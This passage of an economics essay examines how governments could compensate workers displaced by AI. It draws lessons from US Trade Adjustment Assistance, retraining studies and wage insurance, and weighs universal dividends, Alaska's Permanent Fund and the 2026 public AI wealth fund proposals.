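The remaining alternative is to change what companies invent, so that fewer people need compensation. Suppose a company can design a medical AI in two ways. One design replaces nurses, so that the owners gain 100 and the nurses lose 60. The other helps nurses treat more patients, so that the owners gain 25 and the nurses gain 5. The company will choose to replace the nurses. If moving money cost nothing, this would be better for society, because the total gain is 40 instead of 30. But if a third of every dollar is lost in transfer, the owners have to give up 90 to cover the nurses' loss of 60. This leaves a gain of 10 instead of 30, so the design that helps nurses is better.

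Korinek and Stiglitz make this argument in general terms in later work, which Korinek and Lockwood describe. A tax on technologies that replace workers gives companies a reason to develop ones that make workers more valuable. The tax can therefore be worthwhile, even though it wastes some output, if compensating people afterwards would waste more.

The government would have to judge which inventions help workers, and the same invention can help or hurt them. Software that lets one translator do the work of five raises translators' pay if customers then want much more translation, but otherwise puts most of them out of work. Steering invention also stops working once AI can do nearly everything that people can, because little human work is left for it to make more valuable. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to have to rely on taxes by then, although governments could still steer invention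 towards making necessities cheaper.

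## Paying those who lose: lessons from Trade Adjustment Assistance

Once a government has raised the money, it has to pay the people who lost. The United States tried to do this for sixty years through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Like AI, freer trade can make a country richer while some of its people lose their livelihoods, so TAA shows what happened when a government promised to compensate them.

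### From the 1962 bargain to the 2022 lapse

The idea of trade adjustment assistance came from the United Steelworkers, whose president, David McDonald, proposed it to a commission on trade policy in 1954. The commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1. Soon afterwards, John F. Kennedy, then a senator, introduced a similar bill (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). As president, Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and needed the unions' support. He argued that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact."

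The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 paired lower tariffs with help for the workers they hurt. Together with unemployment insurance, the new allowances could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and people in training could get another 26 weeks. But workers had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that trade agreements had caused the rise in imports. Congress had tightened this wording during negotiations, and the tariff commission that judged the claims read it even more strictly. For more than six years, the commission approved none of the 26 applications it received. The first approvals came in November 1969.

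In 1974, as part of negotiations to make trade deals easier to pass, Congress loosened the eligibility test and required a decision within 60 days. The programme approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. President Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the allowances in 1981, and his administration became much stricter about claims. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in each of the next two years. Far fewer people applied after that, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed.

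TAA grew again whenever a president needed votes for a trade deal. The largest later expansion came in 2009, during the recession, when Congress admitted service workers for the first time, lengthened the allowances and made wage insurance for older workers permanent. About 280,000 workers qualified in the 2010 fiscal year. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and since then it has helped only workers who already had approval. Tariffs had come down long before then, so the unions' consent mattered much less.

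### How a worker got help

Before a worker could apply, someone had to file a petition with the Department of Labor, within a year of the layoffs, on behalf of everyone who had lost a job at the plant. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) reports that groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions and companies 36 percent, while unions and state career centres filed most of the rest. An investigator in Washington then checked whether imports had taken the plant's sales, the firm had moved production abroad, or the plant had supplied or bought from another plant where either had happened. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant over roughly three years was eligible.

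Petitions covered about 8.2 million workers between 1974 and 2016, and investigators approved the claims of about 63 percent of them. A cooperative employer seems to have helped, since approval rates were 22 percentage points higher for petitions from companies than for those from state career centres.

Approval alone didn't bring any money. The state had to get a list of names from the employer and write to each worker, who then had to visit an office and enrol. Under the rules Congress passed in 2002, a worker also had to start training within 8 weeks of the approval or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever was later, or get a waiver. Anyone who missed the deadline lost the income support. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that only about half of the eligible workers received any substantial help. Of those, nearly all got income support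 and about half got training. Some got help only months or even years after losing their jobs.

### Did it help the people it reached?

The two best-known evaluations of TAA reached opposite conclusions. The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates carried out one of them with Department of Labor funding. They compared workers who used TAA, from plants approved in the year to October 2006, with unemployment insurance claimants who didn't qualify for TAA. The two groups had similar ages, schooling, work histories and local job markets.

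People who used TAA spent an average of 80 weeks in the programme, so they earned less than the comparison group in the first two years. They never clearly overtook that group, and in the fourth year they were still earning about $3,300 less, by Mathematica's main estimate. Of those who had trained for an occupation and had a job by then, only 37 percent were working in that occupation.

*The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012) found a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant over four years. Participants themselves lost $26,837 of this, even after counting their extra benefits and lower taxes, and the rest of society lost $26,965. If that is right, a programme meant to compensate people left them worse off, on average, than if they had never joined. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used these results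 to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

Hyman instead compared workers whose cases went to different investigators. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, and the department assigned cases mainly to whoever had time, so which investigator a plant got was close to chance. Suppose a strict investigator approves 50 of every 100 workers and a lenient one approves 70. If the lenient investigator's workers earn $10,000 more on average over the next ten years, the extra 20 approvals must account for the whole difference, which comes to $50,000 for each extra worker approved.

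That is roughly what Hyman found, using records for about 300,000 workers. Workers approved for assistance gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who weren't approved. About two thirds of the gain came from spending more time employed and one third from higher wages. In places with high unemployment, approval also made workers much more likely to move to another area or industry. But the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suspects that the short courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

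The evaluations disagree partly because they compare different people. A worker who expected to find a job quickly had little reason to join a long programme, so the people who used TAA may have had worse prospects than the workers they were matched with, in ways that no survey recorded. One of Mathematica's own checks gives this some support. When it compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, which leaves out those who found work quickly, the net loss to society fell by half to $27,494. That figure may understate the loss, because TAA itself encouraged people to stay on benefits longer.

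Timing also mattered, because about half of the trainees in Mathematica's study finished after the 2007–2009 recession had begun, when many of the workers they were matched with were already back at work. The Heritage Foundation points out that the recession probably lowered earnings in both groups, but only the trainees had been out of the job market until it arrived. The short follow-up is a weaker explanation, because the gains in Hyman's data began as soon as training ended, so four years should have been long enough to see some of them.

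*Further Education During Unemployment* (Leung and Pei, 2023) also cautions that the two evaluations estimate different quantities. Hyman's result comes from borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would deny. At those plants it was unclear whether imports had caused the layoffs, and new machines may have played a part. Their workers are therefore probably the more relevant group for AI.

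Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because workers could choose whether to use TAA but not who judged their case. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. The $50,000 is an average over everyone who became eligible, including those who never took part. D'Amico and Schochet found that eligible workers who didn't take part earned about the same as similar workers elsewhere. If half of Hyman's workers took part and the rest gained nothing, participants gained about $100,000 each on average. That is nearly four years of their old pay, which averaged about $27,000 a year, and most of the courses lasted two years or less.

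Even $50,000 would cover much of a displaced worker's loss. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, a displaced man who had earned $27,000 a year loses between $38,000 and $75,000 over twenty years. That range discounts later losses, so the comparison is only rough.

The extra tax that TAA recipients paid on their higher earnings didn't cover the programme's cost, so other taxpayers had to fund the difference, presumably out of the gains from trade. Hyman calculates that TAA returned about 9 percent a year to society if raising each dollar of tax wastes 25 cents, and nothing if it wastes 75 cents.

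### Retraining outside TAA

Most displaced workers who retrain never use a special programme. In Ohio, Leung and Pei followed people who claimed unemployment insurance between 2004 and 2011. Nearly 88,000 of them enrolled in public colleges or technical centres, compared with 27,000 who trained through the main federal workforce programme. Those who enrolled earned less than similar workers for two years, then about 6 percent more in the third and fourth years. In an early group tracked for longer, the gain reached 13 percent after ten years. Much of the gain came from people who moved into health care.

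Daniel, the claims handler whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000, would get back $2,700 a year from a 6 percent gain and $5,850 from a 13 percent gain. Even the larger gain would cover less than half of his $15,000 loss.

The federal programme, now called the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, rarely moves people out of work that machines can do. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed more than 23 million records and found that 45 percent of participants went back to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. The typical participant ended up in work that was about as routine as before and paid about the same. The programme's real results were probably worse, because these figures leave out people who didn't find a job afterwards. Only about 5 percent of participants got any training, and the rest mostly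 got help looking for work. Apprenticeships had the best results but made up just 2 percent of the training, and employers may have picked apprentices who would have done well anyway.

The results look better for the few who get training. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees with similar people who got only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised quarterly earnings by about $1,000 before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed jobs.

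A gain of $12,000 a year would cover four fifths of Daniel's loss. But people who sign up for training may be more determined than those who don't, so some of the gain may not come from the training. The gain also depends on there being well-paid jobs that AI can't do and few enough people competing for them. If a million office workers trained as nurses and electricians at once, they would push down pay in those jobs.

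### Wage insurance

The most successful part of TAA required no training. If a worker aged 50 or over took a new job that paid less than the old one, the programme paid up to half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. The total couldn't exceed $10,000, and the new job couldn't pay more than $50,000.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who had lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age for wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which gives some people a reason to stop working. To remove this effect, they looked at how employment changed at 50 among workers whose petitions had failed and who therefore couldn't get wage insurance at any age.

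Wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect had disappeared after four years, as the others found work too. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting the subsidy, than the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from going back to work about three months sooner. The new jobs were no worse than the ones other workers found, although some economists had worried that the subsidy would push people into bad jobs. It also didn't help people move into growing industries, as others had hoped it would.

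The extra tax and the savings on unemployment insurance exceeded the payments, so older workers gained and taxpayers didn't lose. This comes close to an actual Pareto improvement. Other jobseekers could have lost if the insured workers took jobs that would otherwise have gone to them, but that risk was small because fewer than 0.3 percent of people claiming unemployment insurance qualified.

Wage insurance would lower pay offers more if AI displaced millions of people and they were all insured. Employers would then know that most applicants had the insurance and could offer less. If a firm cut its offer by $1,000, the government would make up $500 of that, so the worker would have less reason to refuse.

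Wage insurance also covered very little of a long-lasting loss. If Daniel had been 50 when his pay fell by $15,000 a year, half the difference for two years would have come to $15,000, but the cap would have limited him to $10,000. That is about 6 percent of the $163,000 needed, at 5 percent interest, to replace his lost pay until he was 65. The subsidy might also have helped him find work sooner. At 45, he would have been too young to qualify.

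### The workers it missed

TAA was always small compared with the losses from trade. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 of them started training. At 130,000 workers a year, TAA would have taken about fifteen years to cover 2 million people, even if it had helped only those who lost their jobs to Chinese imports.

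Until 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance excluded service workers, and it never covered the barber or café owner whose customers had worked at the closed factory. Other workers were eligible, but nobody filed a petition for them or they never heard about the programme. Leibenluft blames much of this on a fear of helping the wrong people. Officials put so much effort into keeping out workers whose losses had other causes that they failed to reach many whom imports had hurt. The 1974 law provided for a trust fund that would grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect.

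Low spending per person wasn't the problem. Hyman and colleagues report that TAA spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 workers between 2009 and 2022, or $27,000 each. Spending that much on each of a million people displaced by AI in a year would cost $27 billion. That is affordable, but only about a ninth of the $250 billion needed to replace the lost earnings of a million people like Daniel.

### Did compensation reduce opposition to trade?

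Dolfin and Schochet point out that their negative result leaves out what may have been TAA's main benefit, which was helping free-trade measures pass. If TAA made them even slightly easier to pass, the gains from trade would outweigh the programme's losses. Nobody knows whether it did, but three studies that Leibenluft describes suggest that it reduced the backlash against trade.

Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 presidential election and found that the governing party lost more votes over job losses caused by foreign competition than over other job losses. The effect was stronger where the government had turned down more of the workers who applied for TAA. Margalit checked whether officials had rejected more claims in Democratic-leaning areas and found that they hadn't.

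Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found, using 25 years of records, that counties where more TAA petitions had succeeded in the past made fewer requests for tariffs. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade deals in 2016, did slightly worse in counties with higher TAA approval rates, in both the Republican primary and the general election.

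None of these studies could assign aid at random, and the counties that won approval may have differed in other ways. The 2016 effect was also modest. Still, the findings agree, and they suggest that a promise of help may do little to win people over if officials then refuse to honour it. Unions came to call TAA "burial insurance", a small payment for a job their members would rather have kept. It would be risky for a government to rely on a similar programme to win support for AI unless most people who lose their jobs can get the money.

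### Does it matter why someone lost their job?

TAA paid people only if they had lost their jobs because of imports. A programme for AI could copy this rule, but it would be much harder to prove that AI had caused a job loss. Customs officials count imports, and an investigator can ask a factory's customers whether they now buy from abroad. Even so, investigators struggled to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

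AI leaves less evidence than imports do. Daniel's employer might have replaced him with software, lost business to a rival that uses AI, or cut staff because of a recession and then found that AI could cover the work. In the last case, it isn't even clear whether AI should count as the cause. Employers would also have reasons to misreport why they cut jobs. A firm that wants to impress investors may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity or a special tax may deny that AI played a part.

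Suppose AI caused 60 of every 100 layoffs and investigators judged 80 percent of all cases correctly. They would approve 48 of the 60 people who lost their jobs to AI and wrongly reject 12. They would also wrongly approve 8 of the other 40. If only half of the approved workers then used the programme, as happened with TAA, it would reach 24 of the 60. Helping all 100 would mean paying for 100 people instead of 56, but the state could start payments as soon as someone claimed unemployment insurance, without waiting for an investigation.

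Leibenluft therefore favours better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for groups that AI hits especially hard. President Nixon made a similar proposal in 1973, to phase out TAA and raise unemployment benefits for everyone. Broad support is also arguably fairer, because it would be odd to pay a well-off claims handler generously for losing a job to AI while giving little to a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

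The European Union created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006 for workers who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. Since 2021, the fund has covered large restructurings whatever the cause, including automation. National governments apply for the money, which pays for things like training and job-search help but isn't meant to replace lost wages. The fund still usually requires at least 200 layoffs, so people who lose their jobs at small firms mostly get nothing from it.

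The best argument for targeting is that it costs less, and a Pareto improvement from AI doesn't require making up for losses that AI didn't cause. Suppose AI displaces a million people like Daniel in a year and other causes displace two million more. Fully compensating only the first group costs $250 billion, while compensating everyone costs $750 billion. A government that treats all three million alike will probably give each of them much less than they lost. AI would then leave many people worse off, even though the government was spending more than the $250 billion needed to compensate them fully.

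People who lose their jobs to AI may also lose more than other displaced workers, since AI may take the jobs they would look for next. The studies of voting and tariffs all concern aid that people could connect with trade, whereas a general rise in unemployment benefits might not make anyone feel compensated for AI.

One compromise is to pay everyone a basic amount and to presume that AI caused the layoffs in certain occupations. Leibenluft suggests that workers in high-risk occupations could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. The government would have to draw up the list and keep it current, and every occupation would have a reason to lobby for a place on it. If translators were on the list, some would get money for layoffs that AI didn't cause, but that would cost much less than investigating every case. Firms might also lay people off more readily if they knew the government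 would support those workers, a risk Hyman also saw in TAA.

Another option is to target aid at the people who will find it hardest to recover. According to *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, 34.7 million Americans work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, and 23.9 million of them are better placed than most workers to handle a job loss. Another 3.3 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Concentrating aid on the 3.3 million would do the most good per dollar and wouldn't require anyone to prove what caused a layoff. But a worker with savings and good prospects who ends up earning $15,000 less is still worse off, so this policy would reduce hardship without achieving a Pareto improvement.

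Employers and unions have sometimes set up their own programs to help displaced workers. In the 1960s, some created automation funds, which workers and managers ran together with outside experts. The fund at the meatpacking company Armour did badly at first, but the people running it learned from their mistakes, and it helped workers retrain or move to other towns. Such a fund doesn't need a federal investigator to determine why jobs were lost, because the people running it already know. But it does need a union or something like one, which few American office workers have.

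All of these schemes require a layoff, so they would miss graduates whom no firm hires and people who keep their jobs at lower pay. They would also miss Ana, the translator, who has clients instead of an employer and can lose her work without being laid off.

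## Paying everyone: dividends and public wealth funds

A dividend is an equal, regular payment to every resident. Ana would get it without anyone having to establish why her clients left, and so would the graduate whom no firm hired and the café owner whose customers worked at the closed office. Few people feel ashamed of taking money that everyone gets, and a programme that pays every voter has more defenders than one that pays a few laid-off workers. A dividend also largely preserves people's reason to work, because it doesn't shrink when they earn more, whereas a top-up to Ana's old pay would.

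The trouble is that everyone gets the same payment, while some people have lost a great deal and others nothing.

### Equal payments and unequal losses

Displaced workers in Pennsylvania lost 25 percent of their earnings, which would be $20,000 a year for a worker who earned $80,000. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of assets, that would hold half the shares in the largest American AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, suggests paying out 5 percent of the fund each year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million residents, which would replace about a twentieth of the worker's loss. If she had a partner and two children, the household would get about $4,100, only about a fifth of the loss.

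A fund would need $400,000 per resident, or $136 trillion, to pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same 5 percent. Norway's oil fund comes close, with more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*), but Norway had a lot of oil and a small population.

Taxes could pay for a larger dividend. Giving $10,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $2.7 trillion, almost 9 percent of GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, about the same share of GDP would keep all cognitive workers at the income they would have had without AI. Spending that money on a dividend instead would leave our displaced worker $10,000 short of that income.

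The $2.7 trillion overstates the burden, because a lawyer who pays $10,000 more in tax and gets a $10,000 dividend has lost nothing directly. But the higher tax rates still discourage work. If raising each dollar wastes 25 cents, one of the figures Hyman used for TAA, the waste is $675 billion a year.

Combining a dividend with targeted payments costs much less than compensating displaced workers through a dividend alone. Suppose 10 million workers have each lost $20,000 a year. The government pays every adult a dividend and tops up the displaced workers' payments to $20,000.

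| Dividend per adult | Top-up per displaced worker | Yearly cost | Loss left if the top-up misses someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0.2 trillion | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | $19,000 | $0.46 trillion | $19,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $2.8 trillion | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | None | $5.4 trillion | None |

The last column gives the argument for a dividend. Only about half of the workers eligible for TAA got substantial help, and a dividend gives the others something. But a small dividend hardly protects them, and a large one costs far more than finding most of the losers would.

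The $350 billion from Sanders's fund could pay every adult about $575 and each of the 10 million displaced workers another $19,425. If the fund paid no dividend, it could fully compensate 17.5 million workers at $20,000 each. In the extreme scenario for 2030, cognitive occupations have over 20 million fewer jobs than they would have had without AI, so the fund might not be enough even if all the money went to displaced workers.

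Universal payment looks better as the number of losers rises. With 10 million losers, paying every adult enough to cover a loser's loss costs 27 times as much as paying only those who lost. If half of all adults had each lost $20,000, paying everyone would cost only twice as much, and investigating 135 million claims might be hopeless.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. Under a 1976 amendment to the state constitution, at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and the legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Anyone, including children, who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year can claim the same amount. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* puts the fund's assets at over $89 billion, which is about $120,000 per resident.

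To test whether the dividend made Alaskans work less, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment trends before 1982. The share of people with jobs didn't fall, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that Alaskans spent their dividends locally and created jobs for others. A dividend might not create jobs for people if AI could do the new work too.

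Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska, found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among Alaska Natives in rural areas, especially among children and older people. The effect weakened as the payments shrank.

Alaska's dividends shrank because the state stopped following its own formula, which sets the dividend at roughly half the fund's average annual income over five years. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money, and Alaskans got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Alaska kept paying less than the formula required. According to Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the payment was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off sum for energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023,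 $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that bought more than three times as much as it did in 2025.

Alaska's dividend is popular, but that hasn't protected it from cuts. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent opposed spending the fund's earnings on the state government. In 2018, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full payment, and the legislature still refused to pay it. Alaska has no income tax, so the dividend competes directly with schools and police for state money. A 5 percent draw on the $89 billion fund comes to about $6,000 per resident. The state now takes out roughly that much and spends most of it on public services, which help displaced workers but don't replace a salary.

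### What happened in the largest cash trials

Alaska's payments are too small to show how people would respond to a dividend they could nearly live on. Between 2020 and 2023, the research organisation OpenResearch, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, tested larger ones. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. A random third got $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest got $50 a month for comparison.

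Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who got the larger payment worked an hour or two less a week. Their incomes, not counting the payments, were $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower than in the comparison group. They didn't find the better jobs that some supporters of basic income had hoped for. With the payments included, they still had over $9,000 a year more than the comparison group, and someone who chooses to give up some pay for more free time isn't worse off. But the government would collect less tax from them, so a national scheme would cost more than the payments themselves.

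In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has been running a much larger trial across 295 villages. Depending on the village, adults receive about 75 US cents a day for twelve years, the same amount for two years, or about $500 at once. A hundred villages received nothing. After two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall fall in work, though many people had moved from working for others to running their own businesses. Because whole villages got the money, the study also measured the effects of recipients spending it at their neighbours' shops.

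A Kenyan farmer with no savings may use a cash payment to start a business, while an American claims handler probably needs a good job more than start-up money. Neither trial was designed to test whether a payment makes up for a lost career. The American trial paid $12,000 a year, which would leave a worker whose pay had fallen by $20,000 a year still $8,000 short.

### The 2026 proposals

Sanders's bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half the company. The company would also owe shares whenever it issued more stock later, including to employees. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business.

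Although Sanders has advertised a dividend, the Senate bill doesn't guarantee one. It authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments or things such as health care, education and housing. Congress would have to approve the spending, as Alaska's legislature does.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, whether or not they already own shares. AI companies would help provide the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman made a more specific proposal in 2021, under which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year and every adult would receive both cash and shares (Diamant,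 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*).

President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes in AI companies. In June he told reporters that sharing in the companies would make Americans rich, and the stakes under discussion were between 1 and 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Money in a child's account would not help a parent who has just lost a job.

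In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes expanding the British government's existing AI investment fund into a National AI Dividend Fund. It would take a share of the gains when the public supplies something scarce that AI companies need, such as money, data or infrastructure. For example, the government could ask a company for shares in return for connecting its data centre to the electricity grid sooner. Companies have been waiting years for these connections, and Microsoft has been offered dates as late as 2033.

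| Proposal | Source of the assets | Who would benefit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Compulsory transfer of half of each large AI company | Everyone, through payments or services that Congress chooses | A seven-member commission that votes the shares and appoints directors |
| OpenAI | Partly AI companies | Every citizen | A nationally managed fund |
| Trump | Voluntary stakes, perhaps 1 to 5 percent | Undecided: children's accounts or a wealth fund | No published plan |
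| Byrne | A share of the gains where public assets help | The British public | A permanent public fund, built on the existing one |

The size of a fund's stake matters more than the fund's name. If a 50 percent stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, a 5 percent stake is worth $700 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that $700 billion each year would give each American about $100 a year.

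None of these funds exists yet. Roll Call (2026) noted that Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. When asked in October about taking a national share, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

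The public is more supportive. In a June survey by the research firm Verasight, which Diamant describes, nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64 percent when the question named Sanders as the sponsor, but it might not last if opponents campaigned on what the transfer would do to people's pensions. In Britain, a May poll cited by Byrne found that only 7 percent expect society to share AI's benefits fairly.

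### When the regulator owns the company

A government that owns half of an industry has a reason to protect that industry's profits. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and voters would notice their dividends fall by about $100 a year. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want a fund partly because it would protect them from regulation and competition.

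Sanders instead intends the commission's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment, even against the financial interests of the company and its other owners. The bill also forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, although Congress could still pay for one with other money. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends".

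The conflict of interest already exists to some extent, because the federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax and so gains when AI companies do well. A fund adds voting power and a yearly cheque that makes the connection obvious to every household.

Whoever wins the next election inherits that power. The president would appoint all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and House, with no more than four from one party. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that Democrats are already considering how to use the stakes Trump's government has bought in companies such as Intel.

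Those stakes are a poor precedent. Fortune (2026) found that the government had put $27 billion into companies and that the holdings were hard to trace. When the government took shares in Intel, it dropped the profit-sharing terms attached to an earlier $2.2 billion grant. Accounts in Trump's name later bought Intel stock. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the assets. Sanders's bill is stricter. It would bar commissioners from owning shares in the companies and require them to publish their votes every quarter. A fund meant only to raise money could hold non-voting shares, but then it couldn't stop a company from doing something dangerous.

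### Too much money in AI, and too little cash

Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, so that Norwegians don't depend on oil. Sanders's fund would at first hold only shares in AI companies. If those shares fell by half, so would the dividend, to about $515. The payout would follow the market closely because the bill averages the fund's value over only one year, while Alaska's formula averages five years of income. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear any losses, and the government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the money would still be poorer than they expected.

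The Congressional Research Service points out that new technologies often attract too much investment and then crash, as railways did in the 1840s and internet companies did around 2000. A fund meant to provide a steady income would normally sell some AI shares and buy other assets.

For compensation, though, there's a good argument for keeping the shares. If AI does little, they will be worth less, but few workers will need help. If it replaces millions of people, the shares may be worth much more, and the fund would work like the missing insurance against technological change. The fund would not work this way if AI replaces millions of workers but competition makes it so cheap that AI companies earn little. The gains would then go to customers and to businesses that use AI, and the fund would be nearly worthless just when people needed it. OpenAI's version would handle that case better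 because it would also own businesses outside the AI industry.

A fund that owns valuable shares may still have little cash. Cameron (2026) observes in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay small dividends because they reinvest their profits. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI-related investment expected in the United States in 2026. The bill bars payouts that would require selling shares, so it isn't clear where the money would come from.

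Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to control the companies or to pay for benefits, but can't keep doing both. That seems too strong. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 24 percent after fourteen years. It would lose control gradually, and if the shares gained 8 percent a year, the remaining stake would still grow in value.

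### The people who already own the shares

Suppose Grace's pension includes $100,000 of shares in an AI company. The company issues as many new shares as already exist and gives them to the government. If the company is worth the same as before, Grace's shares are now worth $50,000.

Whether AI has left her worse off depends on when she bought her shares. If she paid $10,000 years ago and AI caused the rise, she's still much richer than she would have been without AI. If she paid $100,000 last month, the gains from AI went to whoever sold her the shares. Without AI she would have had $100,000 in something else, so she's $50,000 worse off. A tax on shares takes money from their current owners, and some of the biggest winners may have already sold.

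Grace would also get the dividend. At a 5 percent interest rate, $1,030 a year forever is worth $20,600 today, so she would still be $29,400 behind. Someone in her position who held less than about $41,000 in AI shares would come out ahead, as long as the dividend lasted and the shares kept their value. Many people might own that much without having chosen to, because many pension funds track the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, and eight large technology companies make up over 40 percent of it. Foreign shareholders would lose half of their holdings and get no dividend.

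The shares probably wouldn't keep their value, either. Cameron argues that they would fall because Sanders openly wants the power to slow the companies down. If they fell by 30 percent, Grace would have $35,000, and the dividend would be only about $720. Analysts quoted by The Center Square also expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a company as American if, for example, its old shareholders still own most of it after the move. But the bill couldn't stop investors from starting new companies abroad.

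Sanders answers that AI was built from humanity's books, art and code, so the public is only claiming its own share. Someone who accepts this may think that Grace deserves no compensation, but she has still lost $50,000, just as a translator loses income when a licence that kept her pay high disappears. AI shareholders as a group might well pass the Pareto test even after giving up half, because AI has made many of them rich. Recent buyers, who are an identifiable group, would fail it.

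Even a gentler plan that took only half of any future rise would lower the value of Grace's $100,000 in shares today, because their price already includes the chance of that rise. Suppose her shares have an equal chance of being worth $200,000 or nothing. If the government takes half of any gain above $100,000, she ends up with either $150,000 or nothing, so the shares are worth $75,000 today. Altman's 2.5 percent a year would take about 27 years to reduce existing owners' stake to half of the company, but investors would pay less for the shares as soon as they expected the tax.

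Byrne's approach avoids this problem because the company has to agree. If an earlier grid connection is worth £100 million to a data centre's owners and the government asks for shares worth £50 million, the owners are still £50 million better off. But others waiting for a connection might lose their place in the queue. The government also has a limited number of such favours to sell.

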